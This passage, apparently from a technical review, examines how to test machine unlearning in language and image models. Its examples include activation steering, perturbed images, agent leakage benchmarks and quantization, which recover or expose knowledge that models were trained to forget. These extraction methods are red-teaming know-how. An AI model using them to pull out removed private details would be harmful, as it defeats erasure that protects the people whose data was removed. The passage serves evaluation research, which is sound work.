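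However, in a different analysis, the researchers scaled every activation to the same length and plotted the two directions of greatest variation. This already separated the two models on Chinese questions by layer 10. The unlearned model's activations also did not return to those of the pretrained model, which the researchers interpret as a sign that knowledge remained. But the pretrained model had never seen any of the 200 authors, and the unlearned model was supposed to remember 198 of them, so the right comparison would be a model fine-tuned on only those 198.

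Their best evidence for suppression comes from changing the activations during a run. They made a second model forget other authors and recorded the average change this caused at each layer. They then subtracted that direction from the activations of the first unlearned model at three consecutive layers. This recovered about half of the lost performance in Qwen and 90% in Gemma2-9B. Random directions of the same size helped much less.

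The correction was the same for every question in a given language and came from authors outside the forget set. It could hardly have contained the different answers to dozens of questions, so most of the recovered information must have come from the unlearned model's own weights. Xiang and colleagues chose its strength on the forget set to estimate the worst case, but that choice adds very little information.

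The result also favours learned inhibition over the loss of one of several copies, because removing a general change restored answers to direct questions. The correction could still have happened to compensate for a weakened path. The main method explicitly trains the model to give a common response to all forgotten questions, which makes a shared inhibitor likely. Xiang and colleagues report similar patterns for gradient ascent and NPO. All these results concern facts learned in fine-tuning, and they leave open whether facts from pretraining behave the same way.

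### Slightly altered pictures

Inputs to image classifiers can be changed by much smaller amounts. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) removed half the training pictures of one class. The network was still meant to recognise the class, so the test concerns the influence of particular pictures. On CIFAR-10, a network retrained from scratch without the removed pictures still classified about 90% of them correctly.

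The researchers added small random changes to each forgotten picture and compared the unlearned network with the retrained one:

$$r = \frac{\Pr[\text{unlearned network gives the right label}]}{\Pr[\text{retrained network gives the right label}]}.$$

If the unlearned network is right on 90 of 100 altered copies and the retrained one on 75, the ratio is 1.2. Hsu and colleagues call a ratio above 1 residual knowledge and attribute it to unlearning's failure to remove the network's generalisation around the forgotten pictures. On CIFAR-10, they found it for over 7% of the forgotten pictures when the size of the change was about 0.03.

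Small differences of this kind may not come from the forgotten data. Two networks retrained with different random seeds also draw slightly different boundaries between classes, so each will recognise some altered pictures that the other misses. The right baseline for the 7% is the share of pictures with a ratio above 1 when two retrained networks are compared. An average ratio above 1 over the whole forget set is better evidence, especially if pictures that neither network trained on do not show a similar average.

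Hsu and colleagues also argue that some disagreement near a forgotten picture is inevitable. Their proof treats pictures as points on a sphere with $d$ dimensions and assumes that the two networks disagree on at least half of it. In high dimensions, almost every point on a sphere is close to any region that covers half of it. The fraction of points farther than $\tau$ from the region is at most about

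$$\sqrt{\pi/8}\; e^{-(d-1)\tau^2/2}.$$

For CIFAR-10 pictures, with 3,072 numbers each, and $\tau = 0.03$, this is 16%. The result depends mostly on the assumption, though. Nearly all points on such a sphere look like noise, and disagreement on noise is weak evidence of disagreement near real photographs. The theorem also doesn't show that the unlearned network will be the one that gives the right label.

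Further training on the retain set alone left the average ratios well above 1, much like the original network's. Gradient ascent brought the average below 1 even on unaltered pictures, because the network misclassified 61% of the forgotten ones, compared with 9% for the retrained network. Hsu and colleagues regard a ratio below 1 as more tolerable than one above 1, but in a test of erasure, overshooting the retrained network is also a failure.

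The paper's own method trains against altered copies, which it either samples or finds by searching for ones the network still recognises. It kept the ratio near 1 for very small changes and lowered it for larger ones. This widens the range of inputs on which the network stops giving the right label. An inhibitor that detected a wider range of inputs would pass the same test.

### Unlearned models used as agents

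A new task can expose or hide a fact that a model was trained to forget. In *K-Bench*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) placed models inside an agent, a program that lets a model write down its reasoning, call search tools and read the results before answering. They invented 5,000 people with birth dates, addresses and jobs, trained the models on this information and tried to remove what the models had learned about 1,000 of them. They then searched the agent's whole record, including a summary they requested afterwards, for details of those 1,000 people.

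They also ran tests in which a detail was in the prompt or in a database the agent could search. Leaks in those tests have nothing to do with erasure, because unlearning changes only the weights. The relevant tests are the ones where the details were available only from the weights.

With Llama-3.1-8B, the agent's final answers revealed the details in 15.2% of queries before any unlearning, or 68.2% when the summary was also counted. The model had therefore stored many details that its answers left out, even though nobody had trained it to withhold them, so a model's failure to give a fact in one setting is poor evidence that the fact is missing.

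Yu and colleagues then asked the same models directly to choose the right detail from four options, and counted the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer. The table shows the percentage correct. The retrained models are pretrained checkpoints fine-tuned only on the retain set.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
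| Gradient ascent | 59 | 25 | 90 |
| Gradient difference | 61 | 29 | 32 |
| NPO | 95 | 40 | 95 |
| Training to reply "I don't know" | 95 | 58 | 86 |
| Retrained model | 11 | 14 | 13 |

The retrained models never saw the right answers, so they would be expected to score 25% by guessing, but they score lower. Perhaps the wrong options included details about people in the retained data, to which these models had learned to assign high probability. The 95% score is far above both baselines. In Llama, NPO had lowered a measure of free-text recall only from 0.78 to 0.52, and the multiple-choice test showed that the model still recognised nearly all the details.

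After gradient ascent, Llama recalled almost nothing in free text and its general usefulness had collapsed, but it still picked the right option 59% of the time. Mistral scored 25% after the same method. That is higher than the retrained model's 14%, but a broken model would also score 25% by guessing, so the score isn't evidence of stored knowledge.

In the agent, training Llama to reply "I don't know" lowered leakage from 77% to 7% on a scale that gives credit for partial disclosure. But 98% of the runs failed to follow the agent's format, compared with 46% before unlearning. Leakage was low mostly because the agent no longer worked. The model still had the knowledge, since it scored 95% on the direct questions.

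The most effective method in these tests left the weights unchanged. It detects questions about forgotten people and replaces their names with noise before the model processes them. In Llama, this lowered leakage from 68.2% to 0.3% of queries without changing the results for retained people. A model can therefore leak almost nothing in its answers, reasoning and summaries while still storing everything it learned about the forgotten people. Yu and colleagues accordingly describe their criterion as resistance to extraction and do not claim that it shows erasure.

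### Rounding the weights

Compression changes the weights but not the question. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to one of a limited set of values. Four bits allow 16 values, which might be spaced 0.1 apart.

Suppose a weight is 0.32 in the original model and unlearning raises it to 0.34. Both round to 0.3, so compression undoes the change. If this happens to nearly every weight, the compressed unlearned model nearly matches the compressed original, and forgotten answers may return. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (ICLR 2025) reports that, for methods with a term that protects retained abilities, unlearned models kept 21% of the target knowledge on average at full precision and 83% after rounding to four bits. The paper attributes this to the methods using small learning rates and staying close to the original weights.

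The example leaves out weights near a rounding boundary. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.34 to 0.36, the rounded value jumps from 0.3 to 0.4, so a change of 0.02 becomes one of 0.1. When weights are spread evenly between the allowed values, a change of 0.02 crosses a boundary 20% of the time. The average change after rounding is then $0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.02$, the same as before rounding. The combined effect of many small changes that push the output in the same direction could therefore survive, even though most individual weights round to the same values as before unlearning. Rounding is more likely to undo unlearning that depends on a delicate combination of changes, which the occasional large jumps disrupt.

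If simply rounding the unlearned weights recovers forgotten facts, this is unusually clear evidence that the weights still stored them. Rounding uses only those weights, so by the data-processing inequality it cannot add information about the facts, whereas relearning and optimised prompts might. Some compression methods also use sample text to adjust the rounding, and the same guarantee then holds only if that text does not contain the facts. Compressing a retrained model as well would show how many correct answers come from guessing or from other knowledge.

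If rounding the weights restores the facts, that does not show how the unlearned model had suppressed them. A small change can weaken a path to the output or add an inhibitor, such as a single output bias. Rounding may erase either change.

A failure to recover knowledge is also ambiguous. Xu and colleagues found that lower precision did not restore models after repeated unlearning requests, but fine-tuning did. The weight changes had probably become too large for rounding to undo, while much of the knowledge remained. A developer could deliberately pass the test by taking larger unlearning steps, even if those steps erased nothing.

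Pruning, which sets the weights closest to zero to exactly zero, would test something slightly different. With a cut-off of 0.05, it would remove a new connection that unlearning had raised from 0 to 0.02, but it would leave the change from 0.32 to 0.34 in place. Pruning might therefore disable an inhibitor built from many weak new connections but not restore a path that unlearning had cut by setting strong weights to zero. It would also delete weak connections that the original model needed, so the original and a retrained model would need the same pruning for comparison.
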